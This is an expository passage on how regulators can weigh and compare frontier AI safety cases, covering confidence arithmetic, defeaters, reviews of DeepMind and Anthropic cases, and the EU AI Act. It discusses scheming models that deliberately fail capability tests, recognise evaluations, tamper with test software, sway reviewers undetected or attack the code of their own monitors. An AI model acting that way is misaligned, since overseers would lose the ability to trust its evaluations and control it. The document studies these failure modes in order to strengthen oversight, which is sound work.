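A full safety case contains many claims, and someone has to combine the confidence in each into confidence in the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues tried this with a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) for building and reviewing safety cases. The reviewer first checks the logic and looks for defeaters, and only then assigns probabilities.

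Barrett and colleagues chose the part of Goemans and colleagues' template on new kinds of cyberattack. The claim in that part is that the developer will take the system offline within seven days of such an attack, allowing one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues set confidence in these three steps, given the evidence, at 60%, 90% and 80%, and confidence in each of four supporting assumptions at between 70% and 90%. Multiplying all seven figures gave about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, while a more cautious calculation that adds up the doubts gave zero.

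For the whole case to reach 95%, each of its seven components would need about 99.3%. In a case with 50 components, each would need about 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues expected such levels to be extremely difficult to achieve, especially for claims about future events. They also tried estimating the probabilities with language models instead of a panel of human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, which is useful to a regulator, but they can still be wrong.

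Multiplication also penalises thoroughness. A developer who writes down 20 uncertain assumptions will get a lower figure than one who leaves half of them out, so a regulator that ranked safety cases by this figure would reward developers for omitting assumptions.

In Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, the method's inventors stopped recommending either calculation for general use. They now choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims relate to one another. With three sub-claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, the results vary widely:

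| How the sub-claims support the claim above them | Calculation | Confidence in that claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how their failures are related | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they fail independently | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they all address the same concerns | Take the highest | 90% |
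| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The three steps in Barrett and colleagues' example follow one another, so Bloomfield and Rushby agree that multiplication is correct for it. Confidence in the seven-day claim stays low under the new method, at about 22% before counting the last assumption.

The last row lets a developer combine several lines of argument, but it depends on a claim that the lines are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore multiply the combined figure by the confidence in that claim. In their example, one line gives 95% and another 90%, which combine to 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the lines are independent, the result drops to 89.5%, which is less than the first line gives by itself. When the developer can't justify independence, the higher of the two lines' own figures is a more sensible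 conservative estimate.

### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

The strongest criticism of these methods comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) examines twelve techniques and gives examples in which nine of them produce implausible results. For the other three, the researchers had no suitable worked example to start from.

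One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards. The evidence suggests that the developer has dealt with 20 of them but has failed to eliminate the other. One technique still gave the overall argument an acceptable sufficiency score of 0.765, because the good evidence outweighed the bad. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the score fell to an unacceptable 0.079. A regulator using this technique could approve one developer and refuse another with an identical system because the two developers had divided up the hazards differently.

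With another technique, Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

They also found little evidence that the techniques work in practice. The best was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They worry that a numerical judgement of unknown quality may do more harm than a verbal one of the same quality, because people are more inclined to trust numbers.

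Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these examples arise because the techniques calculate confidence in arguments that are already unsound. In their method, the uncontrolled hazard would stop the review before anyone calculated confidence. They multiply by the confidence that the hazard list is complete, so an assessor who distrusted the list could not be 86% confident in safety. They consider the example of dividing up hazards contrived. Someone who splits a body of evidence into ten parts should have less confidence in each part, so the total should not change much.

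They add that words can mislead decision-makers too, as when people's different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they concede that numerical risk estimates contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on them despite their engineers' concerns.

The reply about unsound arguments is convincing but incomplete. It is convincing because no regulator should let 20 controlled hazards make up for an uncontrolled one. But reviewers must still decide when a claim has enough support to count as true, and two reviewers may decide differently. The reply also doesn't provide the evidence that Graydon and Holloway wanted. They proposed testing whether different people reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether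 systems with low figures have more accidents.

Diemert and Weber (2025) say in *Certus* that problems of interpretation, subjectivity, scale and trust have limited the use of quantitative methods. Their alternative lets assessors express confidence in deliberately vague terms and shows how those terms combine. This may reduce false precision, but it doesn't establish that the assessors' judgements are right.

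These objections apply less to the conservative bound, because it doesn't calculate anyone's confidence. It shows only what follows from a given level of doubt, and a regulator can also start from a risk limit and work out how much doubt is acceptable. If the yearly limit is 2%, A's claim of 0.001% leaves room for almost 2% doubt, while B's claim of 1% leaves room for only about 1%. Reviewers then only have to decide whether their doubt about A is clearly above or below 2%, without agreeing on an exact figure. If they can't decide, A has not met the limit.

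### When neither case is good enough

In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very capable AI arrives soon. By such cases he meant auditable arguments that the risk of existential catastrophe from a company's AI is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing them if AI that surpasses top human experts arrives within four years.

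The difficulty lies partly in security, since the company would have to protect its model's weights from the most capable states, and partly in scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that all the available evidence would look favourable, and that even then about a 3% chance of scheming would remain. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the company would have to reduce the risk about twelvefold by other means. Greenblatt saw a 40% chance that safeguards the company could bear would not reduce the risk even tenfold.

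Greenblatt also expected companies to carry on without such a safety case, because a pause of several years would ruin them commercially. Greenblatt thought a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause, since it could use its own powerful models to reduce the danger from the others. These are one researcher's estimates, and someone more hopeful about safeguards, or about using earlier AI systems to speed up safety research, could reach a different conclusion. But a regulator should be prepared for both safety cases to fall short.

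Suppose the yearly limit is 0.5%. Without backup claims, A's bound is 5% and B's is 2%, so neither safety case is adequate. The two developers need different remedies. A's claimed risk is well within the limit, so its developer might succeed with the same system by raising confidence in the claim to about 99.5%. B's claimed risk of 1% is already over the limit, so more confidence in that claim would not help. B's developer has to show that the risk is lower than claimed, probably by making the system safer. A regulator that ranked the two cases by their bounds would put B first, even though only A's claim would be good enough if true.

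If the regulator has the power to refuse both applications, it should do so and tell each developer what is missing. If it lacks that power, or the government has decided that development will continue anyway, the comparison can still help it choose the less dangerous option or restrict how each model is used. Greenblatt thinks ordinary risk analysis often works better than a safety case in that situation, and particularly values evidence of danger that outsiders can understand. The regulator should record such a decision as permission to exceed its risk limit, so that the next applicant can't cite it as proof of what is adequate.

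## Comparing two cases by what would defeat them

Reviewers who can't agree on a figure may still agree on what would prove a safety case wrong. A regulator can therefore collect the specific reasons to doubt each case, known as defeaters, ask the developers to answer them, and compare the doubts that remain. This comparison doesn't require a common unit. "The testers may have had the wrong version of the model" and "the night shift may ignore alerts" have little in common, but the regulator can ask of each whether the developer has an answer and, if not, what happens to the top-level claim.

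A developer can answer a defeater with evidence that the doubt is mistaken. It can also narrow the top-level claim until the doubt no longer applies, for example by giving up night-time use. Or it can admit that it has no answer, assess the risk, and ask the regulator to accept the doubt as residual. On this approach, two unlike cases are equally adequate if the regulator has accepted every doubt that remains in either case, and if each top-level claim still covers the use its developer wants permission for. The regulator still needs a standard for deciding which residual doubts to accept, so the method doesn't replace a risk limit or a safety function.

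Comparing the two cases by counting their defeaters would be a mistake, because the count depends on how candid the developer is and how long the reviewer keeps looking.

### Theories, defeaters and counter-cases

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 aims at "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The reviewer starts with the theory behind each argument step, which is a self-contained account of an assurance method and the conditions under which it works. For example, a developer who argues that a model lacks an ability because it failed a proxy task needs a theory of when such a failure is informative. One condition would be that the testers had drawn out the model's best performance. If the developer writes the theory down, a reviewer can check whether it is sound and whether the developer has met its conditions. In principle,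 much of a safety case could come from a library of such theories. That would make different cases easier to compare, because developers who used the same method anywhere in their arguments would have to meet the same conditions.

The reviewer then searches every claim and step for defeaters. Some rebut a claim by giving evidence that it is false. Others undercut it by showing that the evidence offered for it gives no reason to believe it. For example, the possibility that a model failed a test on purpose undercuts the claim that it lacks a capability, but doesn't show that the model has it.

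A reviewer can also assemble several doubts into a counter-case, a structured argument that the developer has not shown the system to be safe. A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will happen, so the reviewer has less to prove than in the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to risk cases because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them, and because their inventor meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. The objection has less force against a counter-case, which only makes sense as a response to a safety case.

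### Six reviewers and one safety case

In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* described a review in which six people applied this method to Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Each reviewer worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with the company, which clarified its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield, one of the method's inventors, helped design the review, which also served as a demonstration of the method.

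Each reviewer first read the case separately and listed their doubts. These lists already included many of the problems they later developed in detail, and the members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them. The reviewers noted that if they had been in close contact with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before continuing. A regulator with two applications and little time could start the same way.

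Several of the doubts concerned what the case covered. Its top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the argument dealt only with scheming. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, which is a harsh test if the company only meant to explore a method. A regulator has to establish the purpose of each case before comparing two, since one developer may have been applying for a licence while the other was publishing research.

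The reviewers then modeled the deployed system as eleven components, including the staff who set tasks, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools and the monitors. Google DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model. This led to a serious defeater, because the other components might supply abilities the model lacks. A prompt can tell a model with poor situational awareness where it is running and what it has access to. Software that links many steps together can turn actions that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. Google DeepMind could answer by testing the whole system. It could also limit its claim to the language model, but that claim would no longer support a decision to deploy.

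The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. They put forward two, neither of which required anyone at the company to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

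The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents, so neither shows that a deliberate saboteur could cause as much harm. But the CrowdStrike outage still defeats the general claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It also suggests that a scheming model might need to get only one bad change accepted.

The reviewers also doubted that lacking only one of the two abilities, stealth or awareness, would make the model safe. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly with their approval. The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities.

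### Why the reviewers graded the evidence in words

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, the ratio is

(chance of *E* if *C* is true) / (chance of *E* if *C* is false)

As with a clean inspection of a model's internals, a failed test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have passed it.

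The reviewers used five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They gave no point estimates because any probabilities they put into the formula would have been highly subjective, and because the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also thought the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use, which more precise arithmetic would not settle.

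The evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked such stealth in deployment. Situational awareness received the same grades, with moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the tested behaviours and weak support for the claim that it lacked the awareness that would matter in use.

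The grades were low partly because the tests overlapped. In nine of the eleven awareness challenges, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests rather than eleven. Of the five stealth challenges, only the two that required the model to cover its tracks or get past a classifier meaningfully supported the claim. Two others, Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern, were weak evidence against it.

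The two reviewers found that grading forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but said the output was not directly useful. The grades are more useful for comparing two cases, as long as the regulator compares them at the level of the deployment claim. A control-based case might have strong evidence that a red team failed, and a capability-limitation case only moderate evidence that a model failed its tests, but neither grade measures how well the evidence supports safe use.

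### Putting the same counter-cases to different developers

The reviewers built three counter-cases. One gave six arguments that Google DeepMind's tests could not establish that the abilities were absent, any of which would be sufficient if strong enough. One argument was that the company had given no reason to rule out deliberate failure. Another was that the tests recorded only what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that lacked awareness from one that had it and chose not to act on it.

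A second counter-case was against the reliance on human oversight. The company had not said who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. Reviewers may also come to trust the model too much. In Google DeepMind's own Decision Sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. If AI also writes the code for the monitors, a scheming model could attack the oversight itself.

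The third was that no test of a product can justify deployment without evidence about the company behind it. The company might update the model after testing, the model might have tampered with the test software, managers might give in to commercial pressure, and staff might lack the competence or safety culture assumed in the argument.

These counter-cases concern a capability-limitation case, but each has a counterpart for the other kinds:

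| Counter-case | Capability-limitation case | Control-based case | Interpretability-based case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cannot support the conclusion | The model may have hidden its ability | Later attackers may be better than the red team | The method may miss a fault that nobody planted |
| People will not oversee the system as the argument assumes | Staff may approve the model's work without reading it closely | Staff may ignore or misjudge alerts | Staff may explain away a warning from the detector |
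| The company may not keep the system as it was when tested | An update may add the missing ability | Managers may loosen the safeguards | Further training may hide the signal |

A regulator who puts all three challenges to both developers is less likely to be strict about one kind of evidence and lenient about the other. Some challenges will apply to both cases. For instance, the reviewers argued that systems able to cause severe harm typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing a system from the outside. If they are right, this counts against a red-team exercise as much as against a capability test, so it bears on whether either case is adequate but gives the regulator no reason to prefer one.

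### METR's verdicts on mixed arguments

Real documents often combine several kinds of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. One, about capability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The others include claims about the models' aims and claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic supports its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four sub-claims that it rates only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reviewer of any case built on several lines of argument should look for a single defeater that would damage more than one of them. One candidate, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would weaken the evidence from its assessment of the current models, and perhaps also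 from its reassuring experience with earlier ones.

METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its March review. It also used its own measurements, made for other purposes, of how long a task the model could complete. Such evidence is valuable in a comparison because the developer didn't choose it.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of a different argument, from Anthropic's February report, that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating it completely.

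METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's case for that conclusion inadequate. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of further evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

A regulator comparing two developers needs to judge, for each, whether the available evidence shows that the model is safe and how well the developer has argued for its safety. One developer might have a safe model but a poor argument, while another might argue carefully but have no answer to one defeater. If the regulator approves the first because outsiders' evidence fills the gaps in its argument, it should put that evidence on the record. Otherwise the next applicant may conclude that a weak survey of defeaters is enough.

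### A written dissent and individual vetoes

A company can also organise the challenge itself. OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training frontier models in September 2026. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review should work. After the training team writes its safety case, another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run.

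The guidelines also cover defeaters found after approval. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should begin its plan for pausing every affected run. A run should also stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still implementing these practices when it published them.

Giving each leader a veto makes a dangerous run less likely to be approved, but a safe run more likely to be blocked. Suppose each of three leaders has a 30% chance of passing a dangerous run and a 10% chance of blocking a safe one. If they judge independently, all three will pass the dangerous run less than 3% of the time, but at least one will block the safe run about 27% of the time. Leaders of the same company don't judge independently, because they read the same documents and all have reason to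 want the next model. If they always made the same mistakes, three vetoes would stop no more dangerous runs than one.

The written dissent may be more useful to a regulator than the vote. It shows where someone with inside knowledge thought the argument was weakest, and whether the training team had a real answer. A regulator comparing two developers could ask each for its dissent and check whether the objections to one case also apply to the other. A mild dissent could mean that the case is strong, or only that the author didn't want to upset colleagues.

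### How far to trust the reviewers

All of this depends on judgement, and there is some evidence of how well people and AI models judge safety work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals for which experts had labelled the better one. The best AI model matched the label on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25. Newer models did no better when Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

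Choosing the better of two unlike research proposals is close to what a regulator has to do, although proposals aren't safety cases and the experts' labels may sometimes be wrong. Even the human figure of 77% means disagreeing with the label on nearly one pair in four. If three people each match the label 77% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote would match it on about 87% of pairs. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case worked alone before meeting as a group for a similar reason, since people who start by discussing a document tend to notice the same things.

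The results for AI models matter because companies have begun to use models as reviewers. Anthropic's August report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". On this evidence, a regulator shouldn't let a model decide which of two cases is stronger. *TASTE* didn't test whether models can spot a wrong number or a missing definition, and they may well be good at that.

Even a good review is of little use if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that developers who are under time pressure and use AI to write their documents can produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody understands. They propose that decision-makers write a short safety case about their own understanding of the decision, its framing, the system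 in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. For each of these, decision-makers would have to show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and list what remains unclear and whether it matters.

The proposal suits comparisons well. Before officials rank two cases, a regulator could require them to predict what would happen to each if, say, the model turned out to recognise when it was being tested. An official who can do this for a capability-limitation case but not for an interpretability-based one isn't ready to compare them, and may reject the second only because it is unfamiliar. So far, Barrett and colleagues have applied the proposal to an invented robotics company and a published argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They devised tests of understanding but haven't tried them on anyone, so nobody knows whether officials who pass make better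 decisions.

### Whether safety engineering fits frontier AI

Critics including Shlegeris and, in November 2026, Long object that safety engineering is a poor model for systems that are adversarial or poorly understood. Engineers can estimate how often valves fail and add a second one in case the first sticks. But an attacker or a scheming model will look for circumstances in which both safeguards fail at once, so the failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence about the danger. Engineers also know why a valve works and can therefore say which tests matter, but developers of frontier AI often can't supply the theory that a step in their safety argument needs. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

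Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, defend safety engineering in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They wrote before Long and answer other critics, including Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is for collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's development. They share the worry about "paper safety", meaning documents that merely confirm a decision already made, and blame it on AI researchers who have borrowed the name "safety case" without the methods. They also answer Bowen and colleagues, who argued that a developer could stop testing once it had one compelling case, by pointing out that military engineers keep reassessing a system until it leaves service.

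This answers the complaint about paperwork well. It also partly addresses the worry about poorly understood systems, because a company can document how it chose its training data, who could halt the work and what it did after earlier incidents, even if nobody can explain the model. The York researchers suggest that such evidence becomes more important as systems grow more capable. But an aircraft designer's choices are reassuring because other engineers know what each one does to the aircraft, and nobody can say with the same confidence what a change in training does to a model's aims.

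They say less about adversaries. They criticise AI researchers for conflating safety and security, and note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate and that engineers have struggled in practice to move from one to the other. A frontier AI case has to cover both, since the threat may come from a thief, a user or the model.

The objections to safety engineering are strongest against calculated failure rates, which depend on faults occurring by chance. They are weaker against the search for defeaters, because a reviewer can write "the model is trying to deceive us" beside any claim and ask what follows. But the reviewer can't list a trick that nobody has thought of. Two cases that survive the same challenge have survived only the doubts these reviewers could come up with, and a more capable model may find others.

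Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an incident at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather see outside groups investigate the important questions themselves, as scientists do, than check the steps of a safety case. If a developer's claim is too vague to have defeaters, the regulator should send it back before comparing it with anything. An independent investigation may be the only way to find out what a more precise claim would be.

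### What reviewers need to see

Reviewers can only raise doubts about a case if they have enough access to find them. The team that examined Google DeepMind's case recommends that trusted reviewers be able to run tests themselves, read transcripts, observe the monitors in operation and see how results change with different prompts. If a developer can't allow this, it should at least supply run logs, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that the safeguards it describes were in use. When it withholds material, it should say that the material exists and what part it plays in the argument.

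METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a reviewer's access can vary within one company in one autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

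For the section on automated research, METR carried out an embedded assessment, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, and did about six person-months of work, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

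With this access, METR could disagree with the company about a specific judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR was still uncertain after seeing confidential evidence. Bot Mutiny reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

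Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell rigorous evaluators from those who are too friendly to the company. That distinction becomes harder to make as evaluators learn more from confidential material.

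Unequal access can distort a comparison in either direction. Reviewers who spend six months inside one company will find doubts that a reader of the other's published report would never think of, so the more open developer may look worse. They can also settle doubts that an outsider can't, which makes the open developer look better. A regulator should therefore give both developers' reviewers similar time and access, and have at least some of the same people examine both cases. The access can't be identical for unlike cases, but the regulator can require that each team be able to test the assumptions that the case it reviews depends on. If one developer refuses this access, the defeaters that its reviewers could not investigate should count as unanswered.

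## What current law asks of a developer who takes a different route

A regulator needs legal power to act on an unanswered defeater, and a common standard to treat two developers alike. The European Union comes closest to having both. Its AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, endorses one way of meeting them and allows others. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

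### The alternative route in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to endanger public health, safety or society on a large scale. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack. The article sets no limit on how much risk may remain.

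A developer can show in three ways that it has fulfilled these duties. If a European harmonised standard exists, the developer can follow it and is then presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Until one exists, it can follow a code of practice that the EU authorities have assessed as adequate. Under Article 55(2), a developer that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

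Independent experts drafted the safety chapter of the current Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a developer who follows the Code has broken the law. A developer who never signed it may still be complying with the law.

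Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a developer that doesn't follow the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how they ensure compliance. It could do this with a gap analysis, which compares its measures with those in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to the model, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. For developers who follow the Code, the Commission concentrates on checking their adherence, and may count it in their favour when setting a fine.

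The guidelines explain what the developer should send but not how good the alternative has to be. They set no risk limit or margin, and they give no rule for deciding whether one measure makes up for the lack of another. The European Commission's web page introducing them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, says they are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. The Code partly fills the gap because it informs the Commission's assessment of alternatives from developers who have not signed it, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes.

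The article requires the alternative to be "adequate", not "equivalent". On a plain reading, a developer outside the Code has to fulfil the four duties but doesn't have to match the Code measure by measure. The developer would have to explain any difference from the Code, but the difference would not prove a breach. Suppose a developer uses only its own testers, where the Code normally requires independent ones, but lets the AI Office rerun every test. The Commission would have to decide whether this fulfils the duty to evaluate the model, and its guidelines would be little help.

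### How the Commission supervises developers

The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control and cybersecurity among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

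The AI Office soon used these powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. In Mätzler's reading, the office expected developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That would be stricter than Article 55, which requires developers to comply with the duties in the Act, not the chapters of the Code.

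Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100. Reviewing an unusual safety argument takes more staff time than reviewing one that follows the Code, so a small office may struggle to give both the same scrutiny.

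The AI Office doesn't license models. A developer who follows the Code sends the office a report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later, and doesn't have to wait for approval. No step before release therefore requires the office to declare two safety cases equally adequate. It would reveal its view later, if it demanded changes from one developer but not the other.

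The European Commission has started to publish more detailed interpretations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. It also looks at practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a checklist. Lawyers could interpret "adequate" in Article 55(2) by the same methods, but a checklist would be much harder to write because a developer's alternative could take almost any form.

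### Different arguments within the Code

A developer with an unusual safety case may be able to stay within the Code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, requires each developer to write a Model Report. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, and the Code doesn't prescribe which type of argument the developer should use.

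The Code also leaves the choice of method fairly open. Its measures often require what is "appropriate", which the glossary defines to include innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. A developer that relies on such a method has to record its reasons, and the AI Office can request that record.

Recital (f) is the Code's most direct statement about equivalence. It says that if developers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by other means that are more efficient, these innovations should count as advancing the state of the art and merit consideration for wider adoption. This is encouraging for a developer with a new method, but a recital only explains the purpose of the measures. This one sets no margin for equivalence, doesn't specify what would demonstrate an equal outcome, and doesn't release the developer from any measure. The efficiency condition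 is also odd as a test of safety, since it would exclude a method that is equally safe but less efficient.

Measure 6.2, on security, has a more practical rule. The Code lists security precautions and their objectives, and a developer may replace a listed precaution with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the Code lists a policy on removable media to reduce the risk from portable devices. A developer could instead use computers without ports for such devices. The developer then has to explain in its Model Report how the replacement achieves the objective.

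Measure 6.2 works because the objectives are narrow enough for a reviewer to see what a replacement has to do. The Code also describes one of the attackers the developer must plan for, a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. But Measure 6.2 covers only the listed security precautions, so a developer can't use it to argue that monitoring makes up for a dangerous capability.

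A developer whose model would be of no use to a thief may be exempt from the security commitment. The exemption covers a model that is less capable than at least one model anybody can download. A model that is more capable than every downloadable one doesn't qualify, even if it is too weak to help with an attack.

### Estimates without a common scale

Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but the developer chooses the format. It can use a word such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. This flexibility is sensible because the evidence is weak, and a developer forced to supply a percentage might invent one. However, the AI Office may receive "moderate" from one developer and "1–3%" from another and have no rule for converting between them.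 The measure also doesn't require the developer to state how confident it is, so the office could not calculate a conservative bound from the estimate alone.

Other provisions make up for some of this. The Model Report has to compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out everything it can do. The difference should be large for a control-based case and small for a capability-limitation case. If both developers do this properly, the AI Office can see how much each relies on its safeguards, even when they describe the risk differently.

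The testing required also depends on what the developer's argument relies on. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to call the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against people trying to defeat it. A developer that relies on its model's lack of ability must be as skilled as likely attackers at getting the best performance out of the model, and must reduce the chance that the model fails tests on purpose.

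GovAI finds that assessments of biological risk are still difficult to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Most evaluations have focused on ordinary public release. They cover arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users different access, less consistently. This matters for a control-based case because the safeguards that work for the general public may not apply to those users.

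### Capability tiers that each developer defines

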